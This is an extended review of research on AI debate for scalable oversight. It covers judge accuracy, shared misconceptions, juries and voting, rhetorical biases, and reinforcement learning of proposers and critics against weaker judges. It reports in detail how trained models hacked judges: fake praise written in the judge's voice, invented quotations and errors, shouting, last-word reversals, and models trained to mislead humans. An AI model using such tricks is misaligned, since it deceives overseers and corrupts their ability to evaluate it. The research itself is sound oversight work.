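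A judge also has to choose the right thing to check. In an experiment with 106 questions about invented continents, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated, and the judge could ask a few yes-or-no questions of a model that had the source text. When the judge was the same 70B model, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates if the judge could ask no questions, 8.8% if it could ask one and 5.3% if it could ask five. With a much smaller 8B judge, the dishonest debater won 18.6% of debates with no questions and 26.1% with two.

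The small judge usually went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusting the rest of that debater's case. The larger judge's errors more often came from the fact-checker, which sometimes answered "no" to a true statement. Better fact-checking might fix those errors. In 39 debates where the larger judge could ask 20 questions, the dishonest debater never won. The experiment does not isolate reasoning ability, because these judges could not read the source text, but it shows that a little checking can be worse than none if the judge picks the wrong claim or reads too much into the result.

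Weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models resolve their disagreements step by step to reach a shared answer. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average and lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. An agreed answer is easier for a weak judge to follow, but it offers little protection if both models make the same mistake or are deceptive.

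No single measure of ability identifies a competent judge. The gpt-oss judge, for example, was the best of the three at assessing solutions unaided in both code and mathematics, but adding a critic didn't help it on either task compared with seeing the solution alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2 to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

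Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend testing each combination of critic, judge and task before relying on it. A developer would take a small set of problems with known answers, measure whether the critic labels solutions better than the judge does alone, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is practical for code, but reliable answer keys are scarce for research plans and experimental designs, where debate would be most useful. Nobody has shown that a judge who passes the test on code would also pass it on those tasks.

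## Judges' prior beliefs and systematic errors

A judge who can check a critic's claim may still reject it because it contradicts something the judge already believes. The QuALITY experiments mostly avoided this problem because the judges had no firm opinions about short stories they hadn't read. But people have opinions about medicine, technology and which sources to trust, and a dishonest debater can exploit the mistaken ones.

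### Why more judges may not help

Suppose each judge is right on 80% of questions. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the majority of eleven judges is right about 99% of the time. But if the judges share misconceptions that lead them all to get the same 20% of questions wrong, the majority is right on only 80%, however many judges vote.

Both kinds of error occurred in the debates about stories. Inattention contributed to a quarter of the wrong judgments by Khan and colleagues' human judges, and a second judge might have noticed what the first one missed. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, dishonest debaters exploited false intuitions that a second judge could easily have shared.

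Debaters can also choose steps that judges are likely to get wrong. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 steps, and people would wrongly reject ten of them. If those rejections are random mistakes, asking a few more people about the disputed step corrects them. But if they come from a common misconception, a dishonest critic only has to find one of the ten steps and object to it. Similarly, a dishonest proposer can build an argument whose false step is one that people tend to accept.

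The main argument of *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, is that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Kovařík and Carey had already raised this worry in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), where they compared it to finding a "bug" in the human judge. They added that debaters might try bribes or threats, which work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debater could never carry them out.

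### What the theory would need from the judge

In the theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, human answers define the truth, so a shared misconception cannot count as an error. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, tried to relax this assumption in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones.

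Irving's protocol lets Bob, the debater trying to refute Alice, pick a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answer to any of them with whatever he likes. With unlimited debaters, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every such set of replacements. A conclusion that rests on one human judgement would fail because Bob would replace that judgement, but one with several independent lines of support might survive.

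The drawback is that some true claims become impossible to defend. One reader of the post pointed out that the questions relevant to a particular dispute may be a tiny share of all questions, in which case Bob can overwrite all of them. Irving suggested raising ε until the system stops making progress on the work people want from it, then lowering it a little. This sets ε by whether the system remains useful, not by how often people are wrong. Where more time and expertise produce better answers, researchers could also use those answers to estimate the error rate.

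People's accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how safe a debate is. They might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer almost every dispute into that 1%. Researchers can see which questions the trained debaters produce, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

Bob's set of questions is also too large to write down. Irving proposed asking a snapshot of the Bob model, called Cliff, about each question as it comes up, and resetting Cliff each time so that its answers cannot depend on earlier ones. Sampling questions at random would show whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff would have to work out a good strategy before the debate started, which might be very hard.

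### Trusting a single adviser

The theory assumes that someone will find the judge's weak points, but models can also learn to exploit them through ordinary training without an opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on questions about stories and on programming problems, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training did not make the models more accurate, but it made people more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

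People can also make mistakes when the model has not learned to fool them. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and the case for it, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

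After the research, people who had seen only the model's answer were right 74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. Their confidence in the model's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, although by less than when it was right. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Some of that rise is reasonable, because a careful person should trust a source that is right three times in four slightly more after a search turns up nothing against it. But many participants treated any agreement with part of the model's argument as support for its conclusion, and their searches often missed the facts that would have exposed a mistake. Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, but they did no better than the others. Experts thought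 that only 39% of the questions written for wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to answer similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who chatted with it and 73% for those who also read one argument for each answer. Reading both arguments therefore did not make people more accurate than the model alone, but this was not a full debate because neither side replied to the other.

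Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants did best when they asked the model nothing, and each extra turn of conversation was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. The researchers suspect that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy raises accuracy, but it doesn't help when the person doesn't know the answer and the model is wrong. Hard questions probably prompt more conversation, so the pattern doesn't show that talking to the model caused the mistakes.

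When two models argue for assigned answers, the judge need not know which answer the trained system prefers. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the judge can tell, because the proposer speaks first and defends its own solution. A judge who expects the proposer to be right could then give the critic too little weight, and a test with unlabelled sides would not detect this bias.

### Debate and people who start out wrong

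Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims after a debate or a consultancy. The judges could not see the scientific articles that the AI systems could cite. Debate beat consultancy by about ten percentage points overall. It helped sceptics, whose beliefs were further from the evidence, but they gained only 4.7 points, compared with 15.2 for judges with mainstream views.

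In October 2026, Carro and colleagues turned to subjects about which people have weaker beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror-image molecules, exascale computers, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Every false statement fitted a broader false belief. For instance, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to accept the false statement that the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The United States actually banned such flights and held back an existing market.

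Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. They wrote simultaneously, for three rounds of up to 100 words each, and had to stay consistent with the broader true or false belief. This stopped a debater with a false statement from quietly shifting to a claim close to the truth. Across the experiments, 507 people each took part in one session and chose between the two statements before and after it. Roughly half of them began with the correct broader belief.

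| Protocol | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then group discussion (before the discussion) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

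The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. The main finding is the debate group's rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is evidence that debate can correct beliefs, since consultancy produced no improvement and made people more confident. But the gain is easy to overrate because the group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debates had only persuaded everyone to drop their first answer and guess at random, accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points, more than half of the observed gain.

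The final accuracy was also low. Of 92 answers, 38 were correct before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were correct after it. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the range includes 50%. People in the consultancy group had started ten points higher, so they had less room to improve.

The benefit may well transfer to related questions, as Carro and colleagues suggest, but their experiment did not establish this. People read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about another on the same topic, such as a supersonic accident in 2000. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0). Their accuracy was almost the same as on the debated question, but the uncertainty in the difference runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better.

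Verdicts given with high confidence were more often right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. A developer who kept only confident verdicts would have a more accurate training signal, but shared misconceptions could still distort it, because people can be very confident in them.

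People gained more from debate here than in the COVID-19 study, but they started from a lower level. The designs differ in other ways. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. Their questions also depended on specialised facts rather than long chains of reasoning, so the debaters' main advantage was probably knowledge.

### Model judges with and without false beliefs

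Model judges gave mixed results on the same debates. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about six points, but the drop was not quite significant. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not change significantly. Three small open models all declined, and Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%.

A judge that starts near 85% has little room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained only 5.6 points, but that removed more than a third of its errors, whereas the human judges' 16-point gain removed a little over a quarter of theirs. By that measure, the best model result was at least as good as the human one, and the main contrast between people and models looks less clear. However, limited room to improve cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma got worse. Many of the facts were probably already in the models' training data, so for them a debate mostly added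 a well-written case for the wrong answer.

To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false broader belief. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before debates and 8.1% after them. With a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%, so debate pushed it further towards what it already believed in both cases. Under consultancy, accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with a false belief and fell from 92% to 75% with a true one, as would happen if the judge gave way to the consultant some of the time.

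Other models were easier to correct, but the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro when assigned a false belief still rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are weak evidence about real prejudice in models, because the instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view and also to revise it if given good enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

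Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result from role-play. Model judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for people. They also tested model judges on a set of climate claims, of which about 80% were true. A judge that called every claim true would score about 80% on this set, so raw accuracy can be misleading. Together, the two studies suggest that a persona's effect depends heavily on how the researcher writes it.

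### Juries and voting

A jury helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so when errors are systematic, the diversity of the jurors matters more than their number. If three jurors are each wrong on 30% of questions and all make the same mistakes, the majority is also wrong on 30%. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 21.6%, and if no two of them are ever wrong about the same question, the majority is always right.

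UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda asks whether pooling several people's ratings, weighting them by confidence or letting raters talk first would give better training signals. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all three. Voting worked best for people, and weighting votes by confidence raised groups' results from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These voting figures come from regrouping verdicts in the debate and discussion experiments, not from a separate trial. Part of the almost 20-point rise is arithmetic, because voting exaggerates whichever way a group already leans. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority 35% of the time, but if each is right 61% of the time, the majority is right 66% of the time. The final accuracy matters more than the rise, and it is consistent with judges whose errors were mostly independent. Nobody in this experiment was trying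 to exploit mistakes that the judges shared.

Group discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the groups had talked. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority, so the panels were settling on the more popular answer whether or not it was right.

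Without the consensus rule, minority judges in these panels still gave up a correct answer more often (25.8% of the time) than they switched from a wrong answer to the correct one (17.7%). In panels of different models with different personas, the pattern reversed, at 18.7% and 25.8%. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not help panels of identical judges. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

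This supports the case for diverse juries but leaves much untested. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so the benefit could come from either. They also never tried simple voting with diverse model panels, although voting had been the best method for people. Because the debaters argued for fixed statements, the experiment measured how juries do on average, not how they do on the claims a hostile debater would seek out, where the jurors' blind spots overlap. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to know how juries do on those claims.

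The way a panel's scores are combined also matters. *RoPoLL*, a 2026 study of panels of model judges, shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a simple average of scores by any amount. If nine judges give an answer 7 and a tenth gives it 1,000, the average is about 106, while the median stays at 7. Robust methods such as the median can tolerate corruption in up to half the panel, but they fail when most judges share the same error, because the judges without that error then look like the outliers.

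### Arguments designed to exploit biases

Human judgement shapes nearly every stage of alignment training, yet in *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that its cognitive and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined". In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested one part of human judgement directly by giving rhetorical tricks to only one of the two debaters.

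Two language models argued about who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers used four stories and kept the opening speeches the same in every version. They rewrote the later speeches of one side, either the culprit's accuser or its opponent, in one of four ways: repeating an early framing of the case, adding length, using fallacies or using professional-sounding jargon. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

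The rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none of them the other way, so less carefully chosen rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

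If the truth would normally win 55% of debates, a dishonest debater who used these tricks could cut that by 8.6 points, to below half. But honest debaters can use them too, and the study does not show that the tricks help dishonest debaters more. If both sides learned them, the advantage might largely cancel out, though debates would be longer and more confusing. A trick that worked only for falsehoods would damage the protocol much more.

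Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories, which may have been easier, and second in the other two. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to run every story in both orders.

Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognising a trick may protect a judge, but participants identified the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a speaker may be quicker to call that speaker biased. Judges who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to check the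 evidence and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as some courtroom checklists do, but they have not yet tested whether this works.

The researchers told their debaters which tricks to use, so the study measures how vulnerable people are to them, not whether a debater would discover them on its own. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, it did discover a cruder trick to use on a model judge. It wrote that the judge was already convinced.

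## Reinforcement learning of proposer and critic against a weaker judge

That proposer came from an experiment on whether debate can make the trained model itself more accurate, a question Michael had called a main gap in the evidence. Earlier training runs with assigned answers, such as those of Arnesen and colleagues, could not settle it. In three experiments in 2026, the proposer wrote its own solutions and researchers measured how many were right. Two used reinforcement learning, and the third imitated it by sampling many outputs and selecting among them.

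### The training game and two comparison runs

The training game splits the reward between the proposer and critic according to the judge's votes. The judge stays fixed, so it cannot adapt if the players learn to exploit its weaknesses.

Two comparison runs help to interpret the results. Judge-only training removes the critic and uses the judge's verdict on the solution as the whole reward. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and comparing it with debate shows what the critic adds. Verified-answer training also removes the judge. A program compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The results of this run are a rough ceiling on what a better judge could achieve.

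In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported all three kinds of training on competition mathematics. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. They used half of the problems for training and half for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the capability gap developed during training.

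Both players could reason in private before writing, and the judge saw only what they wrote for it. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess.

The judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, ignoring the quality of the reasoning. This made its job harder than the judge's job in the debate theorems, because exposing a bad step does not show that the answer is wrong. Even after the critic exposes one, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself.

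### Training on the verdict alone

In judge-only training, the reward kept rising while the proposer's accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's Matthews correlation declined steadily.

The proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge was the same model throughout, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

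One of the late solutions is to a problem about a secretary's in-box. During the day the boss puts nine letters on the pile, in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top when there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions having typed letter 8. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed first. That leaves one order for each subset of letters 1 to 7, or 2⁷ = 128 orders.

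But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all subsets gives 704. The proposer followed its mistake with a long series of approving remarks, some labelled as the judge's ("Good logic"). The real judge repeated the argument and accepted 128.

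A trick like this works on any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some. That may explain why the proposer's gains carried over to new problems better with a judge than with verified answers. With verified answers, the proposer did much better on the training problems than on the validation problems. With a judge, the difference in reward was much smaller, so what it had learned about pleasing the judge carried over well. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, judge hacking came sooner. They warn that even a few problems on which a judge can be fooled may have outsized effects.

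Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a more extreme case by training a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on its own judgements of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When an answer key supplied the reward instead, the acceptance rate barely changed and accuracy rose by about three percentage points, so the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the widening gap between acceptance and accuracy.

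The accuracy was so low because Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning, in order to study a proposer with a lot of room for error. Let a be the proposer's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am,

which can never be more than 1 − a. A proposer who is right 20% of the time can open a gap of up to 80 points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model was allowed to reason, it was right 84% of the time and the gap was only 9 points. This kind of hacking is therefore most dangerous on problems that the proposer usually gets wrong.

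Adding judges did not help much. Zhou tried a panel of models from three different families that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. After the model had trained on its own verdicts, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers in the mildest of three runs. In a separate test that used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before using the proposer's, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems alone. On programming problems, where a smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, the same rule made the hacking slightly worse. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a judge that accepted only answers matching its own would have rejected correct solutions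 to most of the problems it couldn't solve, about a third of the total. Debate is meant for those problems, but Zhou did not test debate and calls it a distinct and complementary mechanism.

### What the critic added

With a critic, the proposer reached a slightly higher accuracy and kept it.

| Training | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
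| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verified answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues summarise the gain as the share of the gap between judge-only and verified-answer training that debate recovered:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run. The share would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if one point lower. The researchers also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the judge-only peak, but concede that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together.

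More importantly, judge-only accuracy fell after the peak, while debate accuracy levelled off and the judge's Matthews correlation stayed stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues could locate each peak because they had an answer key. A developer without one would see only the rising reward and wouldn't know when to stop training.

Part of this stability could come from slower training. To keep the two players stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its judge-only value. Only about half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly will probably take longer to learn to fool the judge. The three judge-only runs differed only in random seed, so they don't show how long accuracy would have held at the lower rate.

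Two attempts to make the judge's task easier without a critic did worse than ordinary judge-only training. One showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, but the proposer learned to exploit that judge even faster. The other required short, numbered steps, which lowered peak accuracy and did not prevent accuracy from falling rapidly afterwards.

In one debate, the problem was to minimise a product of two sums whose total was 8. The proposer worked out a lower bound for one of the sums, assumed the sum could reach it, and got a minimum of about 15.86. The critic used its 100 words to point out that at the bound, a certain cubic equation has only one real root instead of the three the problem needs. The judge checked this, agreed and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was close enough to look plausible, and a judge reading it alone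 could easily have missed the mistake.

### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. By the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and to treat misleading the judge as a failure of its role. The reward for winning votes influenced its behavior more than the instructions did. Critics with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

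The critic's better critiques pointed to steps the proposer had actually skipped or failed to justify. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number could be complex. These quibbles sometimes won a few votes but seldom a majority. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques in bold type and capitals that demanded the judge reject a "catastrophic, irrefutable" flaw.

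They allow the critic to lie as long as the proposer ends up more accurate, because only the proposer's first solution matters after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whatever the facts. But they regard the shouting as an attempt to hack the judge and count it among the main weaknesses of their results.

The order of turns favours the critic, which can tailor its attack to the finished solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand whatever the critic might say. Word limits counteracted this advantage. In the early runs without them, the critic won by length alone and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

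A word limit stops the critic from padding a bad argument, but this addresses only one bias, which the researchers happened to notice. It doesn't correct a preference for confidence or technical vocabulary, and at 150 words the critics were already more aggressive and could occasionally dominate. Explaining a subtle error may also take more than 150 words, so the limit can prevent the critic from making a good argument in full.

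Even a critic rewarded for honesty had trouble convincing the judge. In two further runs, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for correct labels in the first run, but it improved only slowly in the second, when rewarded for the judge reaching the correct verdict.

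The first run shows that the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, so the difficulty in the second was probably persuading the judge. The judge's verdicts may have been hard to change, or too noisy for the critic to learn what worked. The two rewards are not directly comparable, and a critic in the second run sometimes had to defend a correct solution, which never happens in ordinary debate. Still, the result is some evidence against the hope that a debater that can recognise the truth can easily learn to convince a weaker judge of it.

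### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. The judge could hardly solve a problem in that space, so it had to rely more on the players.

The proposer learned to fool this judge very quickly in judge-only training. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With all three turns, the proposer was almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and only two turns. The researchers had seen no benefit from a reply in preliminary runs with the stronger judge, whose verdicts already remained accurate without one.

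The judge's Matthews correlation started lower in these three-turn debates than in the two-turn debates with the stronger judge, but it fell at about the same rate. This fits the model of Rad and colleagues, in which a poor judge slows the proposer's progress but doesn't reverse it as long as correct answers are more likely to win. Over a long training run, a consistently mediocre judge may be safer than a good one that is getting worse.

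The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. In the two-turn version, the critic mostly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, it too used bold type, capitals and accusations. The judge's verdicts improved, and it paid more attention to the mathematics. But because both players also became more theatrical, the experiment doesn't show that the judge was responding to the substance of the replies.

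In one of the better examples, the critic had no error to report and vaguely urged the judge to check a derivative closely. The proposer replied, accurately, that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the solution.

### Models told to give wrong answers

Training also overcame instructions to cheat. Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and make sure the final answer was wrong. At first it complied, but its cheating was sometimes obvious. On one problem its method found no solution, but it gave 1024 as the answer anyway, which the judge rejected. In other solutions it gave itself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

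As training went on, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, reaching a peak accuracy similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions. According to the researchers, this happened because solving a problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer.

This happened with and without a critic, so it is evidence about rewards in general more than about debate. As before, the critic raised peak accuracy and kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer. With the weakened judge, the researchers also instructed the critic to mislead. The proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates, even though the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them.

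Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that instructing a model to give wrong answers creates a mild form of misalignment. A model following such an instruction has no reason to protect that behaviour from training. A model that had acquired a hidden goal might behave well while the judge was watching, and these runs don't test for that.

### Better solutions from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did hack the judge, but the proposer kept improving. The experiment used problems from the harder levels of MATH, a public set of competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. Some debates ended after the critique, and in others the proposer could reply before the critic spoke again, so the critic always spoke last.

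The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate scored between judge-only training and training on verified answers, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen model itself as the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

In the four-turn debates, however, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it began rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by calling it incomplete and far short of a proof. Sometimes the critic said in its opening critique that the solution looked right, then declared it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The stronger judge's accuracy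 also fell, but more slowly and by less.

The proposer's accuracy can rise while the judge's falls because, as in the earlier example of the strict judge, training depends on whether correct solutions receive higher rewards than wrong ones. The training method in this experiment samples eight solutions to the same problem and compares each reward with the average of the eight. If six correct solutions score 0.8 and two wrong ones score 0.4, the average is 0.7, so the correct solutions are 0.1 above it and the wrong ones are 0.3 below.

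Now suppose that the critic's harsh criticism cuts these scores to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge rejects most of the correct solutions, so its accuracy is very low. But the average score also drops to 0.25, so correct solutions score 0.05 above it and wrong ones 0.15 below. Training still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions, but half as strongly.

The push would disappear if the critic won every vote, because correct and wrong solutions would all score zero. This may be why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit. If so, the critic in the concurrent experiment may have been changing in the same way but had not gone as far. A critic that fools the judge about every solution mainly weakens the training signal, whereas a proposer that fools the judge is rewarded for wrong answers, so training leads it directly away from the truth.

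These results come from one random seed per setting. The researchers also admit that they hoped for a positive result and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for judge-only training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and that the experiment held it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit its reasoning within that limit. The evidence that a proposer can improve under a badly hacked judge is suggestive, but confirming it would take more runs and harder problems.

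The researchers suggest either penalizing the critic heavily if the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time so that neither has the last word. They don't know whether such changes would together produce a robust protocol or whether each would only expose another trick.

### Does the critic need training?

Debate training assumes the critic must improve along with the proposer. Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without any training, using a nested form of best-of-N. For each question, a model (usually Claude Sonnet 4.6) wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longest debates, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge then read each sequence of arguments and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. With replies included, this took about 52,500 outputs and cost roughly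 $500 per question.

With everything written in advance, the researchers could calculate what any amount of selection would do. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of 50, the probability that best-of-n picks it is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected. The top solution's chance rises to 18% with n = 10 and 33% with n = 20. The method first selects critiques that lower the judge's estimate, then selects solutions that still score well despite them. The proposer's accuracy is the probability that the selected solution is correct.

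The researchers used 28 questions on which Sonnet was right at most 60% of the time. They were programming problems, visual puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect. Adding a reply as well improved accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles, but reduced it on the Lean proofs. On the programming problems and the puzzles, debate also did better than letting the proposer reason for longer, so the gain didn't come only from extra computation.

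Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference overall. The researchers caution that their method would miss a small benefit, because stronger selection leaves fewer samples and makes the estimate noisier. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming problems, typically by finding an input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critic could find such an input, and stronger selection made the proposer less accurate.

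One example shows both the promise and the danger of selection. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree, after seeing that it matched one sample case. The simplest test that exposes the error is a tree with a centre and two neighbours, for which the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge remained 59% confident in the solution. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

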